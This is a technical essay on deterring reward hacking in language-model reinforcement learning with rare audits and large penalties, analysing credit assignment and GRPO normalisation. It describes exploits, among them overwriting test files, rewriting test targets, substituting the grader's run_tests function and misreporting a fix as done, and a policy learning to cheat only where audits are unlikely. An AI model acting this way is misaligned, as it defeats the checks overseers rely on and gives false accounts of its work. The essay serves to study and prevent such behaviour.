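# What a Model Learns from a Rare, Large Penalty on a Long Trajectory

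## What is a rare audit with a large penalty, and what might a model learn from one?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring what it produces and making higher-scoring behaviour more frequent. Companies use it in the later stages of training large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Many of the scores come from automatic tests, and a model can learn to pass a test without doing the work the test is meant to check. One remedy is to audit a small share of the work carefully and give a very large negative score to any cheating found. Developers hope that a few harsh scores will discourage cheating everywhere, including in the work nobody audits.

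### Training by reward

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Researchers call the model in training the *policy*, meaning the rule that assigns these probabilities. Because the draws are random, the same request can produce a correct answer on one attempt and a fake one on the next. Training changes how likely each is.

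An *output* is one separately checkable piece of work, such as an answer, a patch to a program or a report. A *trajectory* is everything the policy produces in one episode, and it may contain many outputs. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys work on credit assignment, the problem of deciding which of many earlier decisions a reward or penalty should strengthen or weaken. Trajectories have become long. A single answer to a mathematics problem ranges from about 500 tokens to more than 30,000. Agents, which are models that work through a task using tools such as a web browser or a command line, take 10 to 100 turns or more, and in one software-engineering setup they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Developers often give the whole trajectory one score at the end, so a wrong tool call on the third turn receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

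That score is the *reward*, a number that a scoring program attaches to an output or a whole trajectory without any explanation. The training algorithm samples a batch of trajectories, collects their rewards and slightly changes the model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour. This change, called an *update*, makes text that scored better than expected more probable and text that scored worse less probable. The algorithm then samples from the updated policy and repeats the process, often for hundreds of rounds.

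A *cheap check* is the inexpensive test or reward model that scores every output. (A reward model is a second model that predicts how people would rate a response.) For mathematics, the check may compare the answer with a known solution, and for code it usually runs some tests. An *exploit* is an output that earns reward without doing the intended task, and producing one is also called reward hacking or gaming. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied two coding examples in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*. In an exercise called Countdown-Code, the policy has to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that reaches a target, but it learned to rewrite the target in its own solution file so that the supplied test passed. In a set of LeetCode programming puzzles, the policy wrote its own version of `run_tests`, the function that the grader calls, and the grader ran that version. Exploits like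 these become more common if training continues without audits. The experiments started from models in which about a quarter of sampled outputs were already exploits after unaudited training.

The routine check cannot by itself reveal when it passes wrong outputs. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a version of this by comparing two worlds with the same check and the same training run. Every output that passes is correct in one world, but some are wrong in the other. The check returns the same verdicts in both, so the training record (prompts, outputs, verdicts, probabilities and updates) has the same distribution. A monitor that reads only this record cannot distinguish the two worlds, and no correction computed from the record alone can guarantee fewer exploits without the risk of suppressing correct work. The proof assumes that the check never rejects a correct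 output and that the record holds no other information about correctness. An engineer who reads a patch and understands what it should do supplies that missing information.

An *audit* is a reliable but expensive check that the developer applies to only some outputs. It might be a full test suite that the policy cannot access, or an hour of an expert's time. Reliability is an idealisation, which Li and colleagues state as an assumption of their analysis. They audited 28% or 33% of the outputs that had passed the cheap check, which is a high share. If an audit costs an hour of skilled labour and the training run produces hundreds of thousands of outputs, a developer may only be able to afford to audit 1% or less.

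### Becker's arithmetic

Economists met the same problem in law enforcement, where police and courts cost money and most offences go unpunished. Gary Becker gave the standard treatment in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility, the average benefit across possible outcomes, exceeds what they could get by spending the time on something else. In his model, people who offend have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different benefits and costs.

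Suppose that an exploit gains g, measured as extra reward over honest work. An audit catches it with probability p. If caught, the exploit forfeits g and costs a further penalty F. The average return from exploiting is then

(1 − p) × g − p × F,

and this falls below zero when F exceeds g(1 − p)/p. (Becker wrote f for the whole loss on conviction. Here f is g + F, and the condition becomes p × f greater than g.) With g = 1 and p = 1%, F must exceed 99. The required penalty climbs quickly as audits become rarer:

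| Share of outputs audited | Penalty F must exceed (g = 1) | Audits per 100,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 50,000 |
| 10% | 9 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 99 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 100 |

The last column shows the attraction of rare audits. If offenders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average, then cutting p and raising f by the same factor leaves the number of offences unchanged and saves the cost of catching people. Becker concluded that, for such offenders, society minimises its losses by lowering p almost to zero and raising the punishment enough to compensate. The case is stronger for offenders who dislike risk, since a small chance of a severe punishment deters them more than a large chance of a mild one with the same average. In his account, prison is a costly punishment because it burdens other people as well as the prisoner, while a fine costs society almost nothing.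 A negative reward costs even less than a fine, because the developer only has to type a larger number to increase it.

Becker also saw reasons to hesitate about rare, severe punishment. Judges widely believed that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, and in his framework this implies that offenders enjoy risk, at least over the relevant range of punishments. Rare, severe punishment deters such offenders less than frequent, mild punishment with the same expected severity. He added that juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh. The jury problem has no obvious counterpart in training a model, but the advantage of certainty does seem to carry over. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found that frequent, mild audits worked better than rare, severe ones at an equal expected fine.

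### From an offender to a policy

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, applied Becker's model to language models, with a "solver" that produces answers and an "auditor" that may inspect them. In their version, misbehaviour is no longer worthwhile once the audit probability p, multiplied by the gap between the rewards for a good and a bad verdict, exceeds the extra gain from misbehaving. With an extra gain of 1 and a 1% audit rate, the gap must exceed 100, which is the same threshold as losing the gain of 1 and receiving a penalty of 99. They also dropped the simpler calculation's assumption that p is fixed. Their auditor is also being trained, and once the solver behaves well, inspections lower the auditor's reward and rarely catch anything, so the training pressure to inspect weakens.

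They call a behaviour "incentivized" only when the training signal locally raises its probability. The term does not imply that the model reasons about rewards. Becker's inequality describes how a person who responds to the odds and size of a penalty will act, but it does not establish whether a sequence of training updates pushes a policy the same way.

Becker's offender has some idea of the rule, the odds of being caught and the penalty, and can act on it in advance, even without perfect knowledge or lightning-fast calculation. A motorist who hears that the fine for speeding has gone up tenfold may slow down without ever having paid one. In training, by contrast, the size of the penalty affects a policy's updates only after an audit catches an exploit. If the developer raises F from 99 to 999 and no audit has yet caught one, every update so far is identical to what it would have been under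 the smaller penalty, because F enters the computation only through an output that an auditor has caught. The developer could describe the audit scheme in the policy's instructions, but the policy would then be responding to text, and the effect of that text would need its own investigation.

The second difference is that a statute prohibits a category of act, and a reader can tell roughly what falls under it. A penalty in training applies to one specific stretch of text, perhaps thousands of tokens long, with a particular subject, style and programming language. The developer knows which feature of the text was the offence, but the update is computed only from the text and the size of the penalty.

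In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that reward "chisels" patterns of computation into a network, and that it is usually a mistake to think of reward as telling the network how good an outcome is. He also concludes that trained agents will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. The present argument does not require a conclusion that strong, and it can be doubted. Training could produce a network that has learned to predict what earns reward and to plan accordingly, and such a network might respond to the probability and size of a penalty much as Becker's offender does. But it would first have to acquire that ability through updates.

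If a training run produces 100,000 outputs, 5% of them exploits, with a 1% audit rate and a penalty of 99, auditors catch 50 of the 5,000 exploits on average. The other 4,950 earn a reward of 1 each, and the 50 caught ones are penalized 99 each, so the total is zero and a risk-neutral offender would be indifferent to exploiting. The policy, however, isn't trained on the total. It receives 4,950 small reinforcements and 50 large penalties, spread over many updates, each computed from a somewhat different version of the policy. It could learn that anything was wrong only from the 50 caught exploits.

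### The fortieth part of a day's work

For example, a coding agent handles 40 tickets in one trajectory, each a request to fix a fault or add a feature. After each ticket, an automated check runs the project's tests and gives a reward of 1 if they pass. The agent does honest work on 39 tickets, but on ticket 17 it fails to repair the fault and overwrites the test file with tests that cannot fail, so the check passes. Ticket 17 also happens to concern payments and to be in the programming language Rust, and the agent's report on it is terse, saying only that the fault is fixed and the tests pass.

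Auditors pick one output in a hundred at random. About two-thirds of 40-ticket trajectories therefore contain no audit, and ticket 17 would usually have kept its reward. This time the auditors pick it. An engineer restores the original tests, the patch fails them, and the developer withdraws the reward of 1 and imposes a penalty of 100, which is just above Becker's threshold.

The policy is meant to learn to stop exploiting in general, including in forms and places that no auditor looked at. But at least five lessons fit what happened on ticket 17, and each would lead to different later behaviour.

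1. Do not game the check. The agent solves later tickets or admits that it could not, even on unaudited work and where a quite different trick would have passed.
2. Do not touch test files. The agent leaves the tests alone and cheats by other means, for instance by writing code that returns exactly the values the tests expect.
3. Avoid Rust, payments or terse reports. The agent steers away from these features where it can, or handles them oddly, and goes on overwriting test files in chatty Python patches about something else.
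4. Game only where no audit is likely. Exploits become rare on work that resembles what auditors have inspected and stay common on the rest.
5. Nothing that lasts. The rate of exploits barely moves, or it drops for a few updates and climbs back as the cheap check goes on rewarding the exploits that nobody caught.

The third lesson rests on surface features, which are properties that accompany an exploit but don't make it one. The lesson sounds absurd to a human reader, who knows that using Rust isn't an exploit, but a single penalised sample contains nothing to rule it out. A second caught exploit, in Python and about calendars, would help to separate the language from the exploit, and so would Rust work that contained no exploit and kept its reward. Rare audits supply few caught exploits to compare.

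A policy might also learn a mixture of these lessons, becoming somewhat more honest and somewhat wary of Rust, or it might learn to avoid changing tests at first and lose that habit later. Avoiding changes to tests is partly good, since an agent should not rewrite tests to hide a failure, but it becomes a fault when a ticket legitimately asks for the tests to change.

If a developer tests the agent on another Rust ticket about payments, with a careful inspection to follow, the agent will probably overwrite fewer test files whichever of the first four lessons it learned. To tell the lessons apart, the developer has to vary the kind of exploit available, the surface features of the task and the apparent chance of an audit, and then test again after further training.

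## How does one penalty reach the separate outputs of a long trajectory?

An audit finds that the coding agent used an exploit on ticket 17, and the developer imposes a penalty of 100. The training algorithm must use this penalty to change the probabilities of thousands of tokens, most of them from the 39 tickets on which the agent worked honestly. The derivation of the update shows why the simplest algorithms apply the penalty equally to every token.

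### From one score to thousands of tokens

Write θ for the model's parameters, τ for a trajectory, R(τ) for its total reward and p(τ) for the probability that the current policy produces it. Training tries to raise the average reward, a sum over all possible trajectories:

J = Σ p(τ) × R(τ).

A small change to θ alters the probabilities and leaves the rewards as they are. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the list of rates at which a quantity changes as each parameter changes. The rule for differentiating a logarithm gives ∇p(τ) = p(τ) × ∇log p(τ), so

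∇J = Σ p(τ) × R(τ) × ∇log p(τ).

This is another average over trajectories, so the algorithm can estimate it from a sample. It multiplies each sampled trajectory's reward by ∇log p(τ), the direction of parameter change that makes that trajectory more probable, and averages the results.

The probability of a trajectory is a long product. It contains the probability of the first token, then of the second given the first, and so on, along with the probabilities of whatever the environment sent back, such as test results and file contents. A logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms do not depend on θ and drop out, which leaves one term for each token that the policy wrote:

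∇log p(τ) = Σ ∇log π(token | everything before it).

In practice the algorithm first subtracts a *baseline*, the reward it expected, from R(τ). The difference is the *advantage* A, which is positive for a better result than expected and negative for a worse one. The update from one trajectory is then

change in θ = learning rate × A × Σ ∇log π(token | everything before it).

The same advantage, A, multiplies every term. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) writes the formula with a separate advantage for each step, which would let blame differ between steps, but the algorithm uses the same value throughout unless it has some way to set the separate values. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes this for group-relative training (GRPO), a widely used method that samples several responses to one prompt and uses the group's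 average reward as the baseline. GRPO gives every token the model generated in a response that response's advantage.

Suppose the agent writes 500 tokens for each of the 40 tickets, or 20,000 in all. The honest tickets earn 39 and the penalty subtracts 100, for a total of −61. If the expected total was 40, the advantage is −101, and it applies to all 20,000 tokens. The exploit accounts for 500 of them, or 2.5%. The other 19,500 tokens get the same advantage, even though they come from work the developer wants to encourage.

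Tokens that get the same blame, A, don't all change by the same amount. The network gives each candidate token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. For a chosen token with probability π, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to its score is 1 − π. A token with probability 0.5 therefore gets a push of 0.5 × A, while one with probability 0.99 gets only 0.01 × A. As a result, the penalty mostly changes choices where the policy was undecided, such as how to word a report or which file to open first. If unaudited training has already made the agent almost certain to overwrite the tests whenever it is stuck, the tokens that do so get some of the smallest pushes in the trajectory.

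### Harmless decisions escape blame only on average

The algorithm is still correct on average. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so if some rise, the others must fall by the same total. The average of ∇log π over the possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities, is therefore zero, which is also why subtracting a baseline does not bias the update. When a choice has no influence on the penalty, the advantage is equally likely to be bad whichever option the policy takes, so the pushes for and against each option cancel on average.

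On ticket 5, say, the agent ends its report with a bulleted list half the time and a paragraph the other half, and the choice has nothing to do with what happens on ticket 17. Penalising a trajectory that contains the list makes lists less likely, and penalising one that contains the paragraph makes lists more likely by the same amount. These changes balance over many penalised trajectories, but a single one shifts the probability of a list in only one direction.

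In the earlier example of 100,000 outputs, auditors caught about 50 exploits. Among 50 penalised trajectories, a typical split would be 28 lists to 22 paragraphs, a net six pushes against lists, while all 50 pushes go against the exploits. That ratio would be tolerable if the 50 penalties arrived together, but they arrive a few at a time. Tan and colleagues collected 128 trajectories for each round of updates in their main experiments. With 40 tickets in each, a batch of that size would hold 5,120 outputs and, at the same rates of exploiting and auditing, between two and three caught exploits on average. With two, a fifty-fifty choice has an even chance of going the same way in both, in which case the pushes on it don't cancel at all.

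The updated policy is less likely to sample whichever option accompanied the penalty, so later trajectories offer fewer chances to undo the change. Trajectories without a caught exploit also do little to undo it, because their reward is close to what the algorithm expected and their advantage is near zero.

Becker's case for rare audits keeps the average punishment fixed but lets its spread grow, and a training algorithm has to estimate the average from samples. Suppose an exploit gains 1 over honest work, and a penalty replaces that gain when an audit catches it. If 10% of outputs are audited and the penalty is 19.1, the exploit returns −1.01 on average, with a standard deviation of about 6. If 1% are audited and the penalty is 200, the average is the same but the standard deviation is about 20. The algorithm would then need roughly eleven times as many exploits to estimate the average equally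 well.

Long trajectories also add noise. Zhang's survey estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse with 100 turns and a pass-or-fail reward than with a single turn. It later cautions that no universal multiplier exists, because the variance also depends on the baseline and on how the pushes on different actions correlate. The survey also reports more concrete evidence from RAGEN, a framework for training agents. With one score per episode, agents settled into an "echo trap" of repetitive behaviour, such as repeatedly calling the same tool with the same parameters. This is one study's finding, and its rewards were not rare penalties.

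### Three places to put the penalty

The developer knows more than the basic algorithm uses, because the auditors inspected ticket 17 in particular. There are three natural places to put the penalty, and they spread the blame very differently:

| Where the penalty goes | Tokens that receive its blame | Exploit's share of those tokens |
|---|---|---|
| On the whole trajectory | 20,000 | 2.5% |
| At ticket 17, with reward-to-go | 8,500 | 5.9% |
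| On ticket 17 alone, as a separate episode | 500 | 100% |

*Reward-to-go* is the sum of the rewards from a given point onwards. It leaves out earlier rewards because later outputs can't change them. Nothing the agent writes on ticket 30 can affect the reward it received on ticket 17, so including that reward in ticket 30's score would add noise and no information. From ticket 18 onwards the agent earns 23 against an expected 23, so the advantage is zero. From ticket 17 onwards it earns −100 and then 23, a total of −77 against an expected 24, so the advantage is −101. But tickets 1 to 16 come before the penalty, so their reward-to-go includes it. At the start of ticket 1 the reward-to-go is −61 against an expected 40, so the advantage there is also −101.

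The baseline has to change with position. If the algorithm subtracts the 40 expected at the start from every reward-to-go, ticket 18 gets 23 − 40 = −17 and ticket 40 gets 1 − 40 = −39. Late tickets then receive blame merely for being late. Tan and colleagues identify this mismatch as one of two basic weaknesses of group-relative training on long tasks, because such training takes its baseline from the initial state and keeps it for every later step.

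Another option is a discount, which multiplies a future reward by a factor below one for each step between the decision and the reward. With a factor of 0.95 per ticket, ticket 16 would receive 95% of the penalty and ticket 1 would receive 44%. This helps if work close to the penalty is more likely to have contributed to the exploit, but it would penalize an early decision too lightly if that decision led to the exploit.

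Treating ticket 17 as its own episode removes the blame on the other 39 tickets. The text of the first 16 tickets becomes part of the prompt, and the update touches only the 500 tokens that the policy wrote for ticket 17. Each of those tokens still gets the same blame, whether it belongs to the honest attempt at a repair, any private reasoning, the edit that overwrote the tests or the terse report.

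The right placement for the penalty depends on how the outputs affect one another. If each ticket concerns a different project and the agent starts each one with a clean context, nothing it does on ticket 3 can lead to an exploit on ticket 17, so treating each ticket as a separate episode is correct. But if the agent used ticket 3 to give itself write access to the test directory, and that access made the exploit on ticket 17 possible, separate episodes let ticket 3 keep its reward with no penalty for the exploit. More audits would not correct this, because the algorithm never connects the two tickets. Reward-to-go does connect them, but it also penalizes the 15 other tickets before ticket 17, which did not contribute to the exploit.

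Penalizing the whole trajectory is justified in fewer cases. Suppose the auditors examine the project only after ticket 40. The agent could have restored the original tests on ticket 30 and escaped the penalty, so its work on the later tickets is partly responsible for leaving the exploit in place. The penalty then belongs at the end, and reward-to-go gives the same result as scoring the whole trajectory. Scoring the whole trajectory is also the only choice when an auditor judges the finished project and cannot tell which ticket caused the verdict.

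When audits are rare, treating each ticket as a separate episode looks like the better default for loosely related work. It handles one fairly unusual kind of misconduct poorly, where a change in an earlier ticket makes a later violation possible, but the other two placements spread blame across other tickets every time an audit catches anything. An engineer who finds the overwritten tests can also look through the earlier tickets for the change that made the overwriting possible, and the developer can penalise that ticket directly.

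Testing by experiment whether ticket 3 contributed would be much harder. The developer would have to restore the project as it stood before ticket 3, run it forward once with the original choice and once with an alternative, hold everything else the same and compare the rewards. Zhang proves that such paired reruns give an unbiased estimate of the effect. The survey also constructs two cases in which the recorded text, actions and rewards are identical, but the action's true effect is positive in one and negative in the other. So the record alone cannot always show even whether an action helped or hurt. The developer would also have to audit the reruns, and at a 1% audit rate, almost every pair would show no penalty in either run.

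### How a critic spreads a rare penalty

A *critic* is a second learned function that predicts future reward from the text so far. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older standard method for training language models, trains a critic alongside the policy and uses its predictions as the expectation in the advantage. Through the critic, a rare penalty can affect exploits that no auditor saw.

Take the exploit with a gain g = 1, an audit rate p = 1% and a penalty F = 200, about twice Becker's threshold of 99, and count honest work as 0. The raw returns are +1 in 99 cases out of 100 and −200 in the remaining one. An algorithm that works from raw returns makes the exploit slightly more probable 99 times and much less probable once. The average return is

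0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 200 = −1.01.

A critic that has learned this average predicts −1.01 as soon as the exploit appears in the text, before the reward arrives and whether or not an audit follows.

The algorithm uses the critic by comparing its predictions from one step to the next. In the standard formula, which Zhang sets out, the surprise at a step is

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now),

where r is the reward at that step, V is the critic's prediction and γ is the discount, set to 1 here. Suppose that a stuck agent exploits half the time and otherwise admits failure. Before it chooses, the critic predicts −0.505, the average of −1.01 and 0. If the agent exploits, the prediction falls to −1.01 and the surprise is −0.505. If it admits failure, the prediction rises to 0 and the surprise is +0.505. So every exploit gets a negative mark and every admission a positive one. The verdict comes later and brings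 a surprise of +2.01 in 99 cases and −198.99 in the other, and these average to zero.

A setting called λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the verdict's surprise is passed back to the exploit. At λ = 0, only the last step before the verdict receives any. At λ = 1, every earlier step receives all of it, and the exploit is again scored by its raw return minus the critic's prediction, so its score again depends on whether it happened to be caught. For values in between, the share shrinks with distance from the verdict. At λ = 0.95 per token, a decision 100 tokens before the verdict receives 0.6% of the surprise. In the caught case that still comes to about −1.2, more than twice the −0.505 that the critic itself assigns to the exploit.

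This works only if the critic can tell an exploit from honest work by reading the trajectory. It can detect overwritten tests if it has learned to attend to them. But it may not be able to distinguish a sound patch from one that looks sound and fails only on inputs the quick check leaves out, and it would then assign both the same intermediate value. It could also associate the expected loss with the wrong feature, such as the use of Rust, and undervalue honest Rust work.

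The critic also needs enough caught exploits to estimate the average accurately. There is a 37% chance that audits catch none of the first 100 exploits, in which case the critic learns that exploits are worth +1 and the algorithm reinforces them. After 400 exploits, the standard error of the average is still 1.0, the same size as the true average. After 5,000, with about 50 caught, it is down to 0.28. But the policy has been changing throughout, so a critic that fits well by then may be fitting old exploits, and if training has succeeded there are fewer new ones to learn from.

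Evidence on critics in language-model training is mixed even without rare penalties. Zhang calls an accurate critic notoriously difficult to train at this scale, because it must produce a reliable estimate from thousands of tokens. Tan and colleagues object that a critic as large as the policy takes up a lot of memory and is biased on long tasks with a single final reward. But the results they quote from earlier work don't all favor training without a critic. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, a model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded on 54.4% of tasks when trained using PPO with a critic, and on 72.8% with group-relative training. With a model of 7 billion parameters, PPO did better, at 80.4% against 77.6%, though the runs varied enough that this gap may be due to chance. The larger model may have made a better critic.

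A developer might help the critic by giving it information that the policy lacks. SWEET-RL, a method that Zhang describes, trains a critic on the correct answer and the complete trajectory, which the agent lacks while it works. A critic with access to hidden tests might recognise exploits that are invisible in the transcript. But this would require hidden tests for every output, and if those were easy to provide, rare audits would be unnecessary.

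Group-relative training has no critic and uses the group's average reward as its baseline, so the baseline reflects the penalty only when the group contains a caught exploit. Suppose the algorithm samples eight attempts at ticket 17, of which four are exploits that pass the check and four are honest failures. The average reward is 0.5, so each exploit has an advantage of +0.5 and each honest failure −0.5. At a 1% audit rate, 96% of such groups contain no caught exploit and push the policy towards exploiting. The penalties in the other 4% are large enough to outweigh this in the long run if they keep their full size, but many implementations divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, which shrinks them.

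### Finer credit within a trajectory

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that carry out long tasks, found that a single final signal becomes less informative as tasks grow longer, in both training and evaluation, and that researchers respond by constructing signals for individual steps. Three methods from 2026 do this without a separate critic. An audit has already done part of their work by identifying the faulty ticket, but they might also divide the blame within ticket 17 or find an earlier step that contributed.

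Tan and colleagues assign credit to actions in hindsight. After a successful episode, their method puts the final state into the model's prompt and measures the probability the model now gives each action. It divides that probability by the average over the trajectory, limits the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2, and multiplies the action's discounted return by it. An action that fits the known outcome better than average therefore gets extra credit. The method adds this signal to the ordinary group-relative advantage. On ALFWorld the 7-billion-parameter model reached 91.4%, against 77.6% for ordinary group-relative training, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop, it reached 73.8% against 66.1%. WebShop episodes were also shorter, averaging about 5.8 steps against 7.8 with ordinary training.

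The rewards in those two environments were +10 for success and 0 for failure, minus 0.1 for each invalid action. A failed episode has a return of about zero, and zero times any ratio is zero, so the method does not distinguish among the actions of a failed run. If a developer applied it unchanged to a penalty of 100, the limits on the ratio would keep the blame on each step between 80 and 120 before discounting and normalisation, which is close to uniform. Zhang raises a more basic doubt about whether knowing the outcome is enough to separate luck from causal contribution. If an audit catches one exploit in a hundred, whether it catches a given exploit is mostly luck.

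Intra-group rescaling, a method from Yin and colleagues, adjusts the advantages of individual turns by comparing 16 attempts at the same question. Whenever its context fills up, the agent writes a summary that must cite the earlier turns that proved decisive. The algorithm then compares the cited turns across attempts, treating two searches as the same action if they returned largely the same documents. If at least two successful attempts and no failed one cite an action, the algorithm multiplies its positive advantage by 2.5. For other cited actions in a successful attempt, the factor is 1.5, or 1 if a failed attempt also cited them. If at least two failed attempts and no successful one cite an action, the algorithm multiplies its negative advantage by 1.5, a factor that declines to 1 during training. Uncited turns keep their ordinary advantage.

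On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of searching for hard-to-find facts, this raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 47.0%, against 33.3% for ordinary group-relative training and 41.4% for the best competing method. Without the extra blame for repeated failures, the larger model's accuracy fell to 34.9%, and an 8-billion-parameter model's fell from 40.6% to 26.5%. The smaller model then searched excessively and did not learn to commit to an answer. The test set has only 83 questions, so the larger model's drop amounts to about ten of them, but both models got worse. Where negative credit falls within a trajectory can apparently matter a good deal.

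The rescaling rule would still have trouble with a rare penalty. Yin and colleagues used rewards of 0 and 1, and many attempts failed. With a 1% audit rate, even if all 16 attempts were exploits, audits would have only about a 1% chance of catching the two or more needed for extra blame. The uncaught exploits would also count as successes. If they cited the same overwriting of tests as a caught exploit, the algorithm would find that action among both successes and failures. It would then give the caught exploit no extra blame and remove the bonus from the uncaught ones, which would keep their ordinary positive advantage.

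The third method, from *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), combines the usual advantage for the whole episode with a local advantage, which compares the discounted reward-to-go of steps with identical observations. The weight on the local advantage depends on how surprising the agent's response was, based on the probability the policy gave it. The local advantage gets 75% of the weight when the response is as surprising as the average for its trajectory, and all of it when the response is at least twice as surprising. The idea is that the policy tends to be uncertain where it has real alternatives, and that these decisions need separate credit.

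On ALFWorld this method reached 96.9% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 98.2% with a 7-billion-parameter one, higher than the group-relative methods in the paper's comparison. Those figures come from one trained model of each size, and the competing figures come from other papers. The ablations on the smaller model are more informative because they kept the training set-up the same. Whole-episode credit alone gave 85.9%, local credit alone 84.6%, and the best fixed mixture 93.1%. Shuffling the weights among the steps of each trajectory lowered the result to 88.5%, so it mattered which decisions received the local credit.

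The only penalty in those experiments was 0.1 for an invalid action. Penalizing a caught exploit would raise two problems that the experiments did not test. First, two long coding sessions rarely reach ticket 17 with the same observation, and a step with no match is instead compared with all the attempts at the task. Second, once unaudited training has made an exploit habitual, the policy gives it a high probability. The method relies on surprise, so it gives local credit less weight at that step, though never less than half.

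None of the three papers trained with a rare, large negative reward, so their gains on ordinary tasks do not show that their methods would assign such a penalty to the right outputs. Trajectory length also limits the evidence. Zhang's survey, which covers work up to July 2026, reports that researchers had evaluated credit-assignment methods on trajectories of 5 to 30 turns. Yin and colleagues have since averaged 38 to 39 turns on BrowseComp-Plus, with a cap of 100. The 40-ticket trajectory would take 80 turns at only two turns per ticket.

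## Does the size of the penalty survive the training algorithm?

Becker's trade of rarer audits for heavier penalties depends on the policy update growing in proportion to the penalty. If a developer audits a tenth as often and multiplies the penalty by ten, each caught exploit must push the policy ten times as hard. The basic update does this because it multiplies every token's push by the advantage. In practice, training software adds several steps between the reward and the parameters to keep training stable, and most of them shrink unusually large numbers, such as a rare penalty of 100.

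### Dividing by the spread of the group

The standard form of group-relative training subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread.

Suppose the algorithm samples K attempts at one ticket. An audit catches one, which receives a very low reward, and the other K − 1 all have the same higher reward. Write D for the gap between the two. The caught attempt then lies D(K − 1)/K below the group's average, and each sibling lies D/K above it. The squares of these distances add up to D²(K − 1)/K. Dividing by K − 1 gives a variance of D²/K, so the standard deviation is D/√K. After the division, the advantages are

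caught attempt: −(K − 1)/√K,

each sibling: +1/√K.

The gap D has cancelled out. With 16 attempts, the caught one gets an advantage of −3.75 and each sibling gets +0.25, whether the penalty is 2 or 2 million. Li and colleagues prove that the advantages approach these values as the penalty grows, even when the siblings' rewards differ. They also prove that no response in a group of K can receive an advantage below −(K − 1)/√K.

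The table shows a ticket with 16 attempts. Eight are exploits that pass the basic check and earn 1, and eight are honest failures that earn 0. An audit catches one exploit, and the developer chooses the reward for that exploit.

| Reward of the caught exploit | Advantage of the caught exploit | Advantage of each of the 7 uncaught exploits | Advantage of each of the 8 honest failures |
|---|---|---|---|
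| 1 (no audit) | +0.97 | +0.97 | −0.97 |
| 0 | −0.85 | +1.10 | −0.85 |
| −1 | −2.22 | +1.01 | −0.61 |
| −10 | −3.68 | +0.45 | +0.07 |
| −100 | −3.75 | +0.27 | +0.23 |
| −1,000 | −3.75 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

Making the penalty a hundred times heavier, from −10 to −1,000, strengthens the push against the caught exploit by less than 2%. The seven uncaught exploits still have positive advantages, so the update makes them more probable. A heavy penalty weakens that reinforcement, from +0.97 without an audit to about +0.25, and the update no longer punishes the honest failures. But at −1,000 the algorithm rewards an honest failure and an uncaught exploit almost equally, and it would reward a correct solution about as much.

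Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) derived this loss of contrast independently in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*. (They divide by K rather than K − 1 in the variance, which gives −3.87 and +0.26 for 16 attempts.) They also showed that replacing the average with a more robust midpoint doesn't solve the problem. With one scale for the whole group, either the extreme response gets an unlimited advantage or the differences among the others vanish. They therefore squash extreme rewards before computing the scale, which protects the other responses. But they treat extreme rewards as contamination, whereas a developer who imposes a rare penalty wants the extreme value to count.

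Even a modest penalty can have no more effect than an ordinary failure. The derivation in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) covers groups of equal successes with some added zeros. With 15 successes and one zero, the failure receives an advantage of −3.75, the lowest possible in a group of 16. An agent that admits failure while the other 15 pass by exploiting therefore receives the same push as a caught exploit with the heaviest penalty the developer can set.

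Smaller groups limit the penalty more tightly. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the reward difference, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 however large the gap. With 64 responses, the lowest possible advantage is −7.9. Some implementations normalise over a whole batch instead of a group, which applies the same formula to the batch. A lone penalty among 5,120 outputs could then get an advantage of about −72, and each other output would get about +0.01. This limit is much looser, but it still doesn't depend on the size of the penalty.

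Developers can leave out the division, as Dr. GRPO, a variant of group-relative training, does. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the division, rather than the subtraction of the average, as the step that changes what the training optimises.

### A capped penalty needs frequent audits

Because of the cap, even a very large penalty discourages an exploit only if audits are frequent enough. Suppose a group of 16 attempts contains one exploit and 15 honest failures. If no audit catches the exploit, it is the only attempt that passes, and it gets an advantage of +3.75. If an audit catches it and the penalty puts it below the failures, it gets −3.75. At an audit rate of p, its average advantage is 3.75 × (1 − 2p), which favours the exploit whenever the developer audits fewer than half of such attempts. At a 1% audit rate the average is about +3.7,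 and a larger penalty does not reduce it.

The floor is lower when the group contains more exploits, because catching one weakens the reinforcement of the others. The next table assumes that auditors check each exploit independently with probability p and that the penalty is as heavy as possible. It gives the audit rate at which the summed advantage of the exploits is zero on average.

| Exploits among 16 attempts (the rest are honest failures) | Audit rate needed, however heavy the penalty |
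|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 4 | 23% |
| 8 | 16% |

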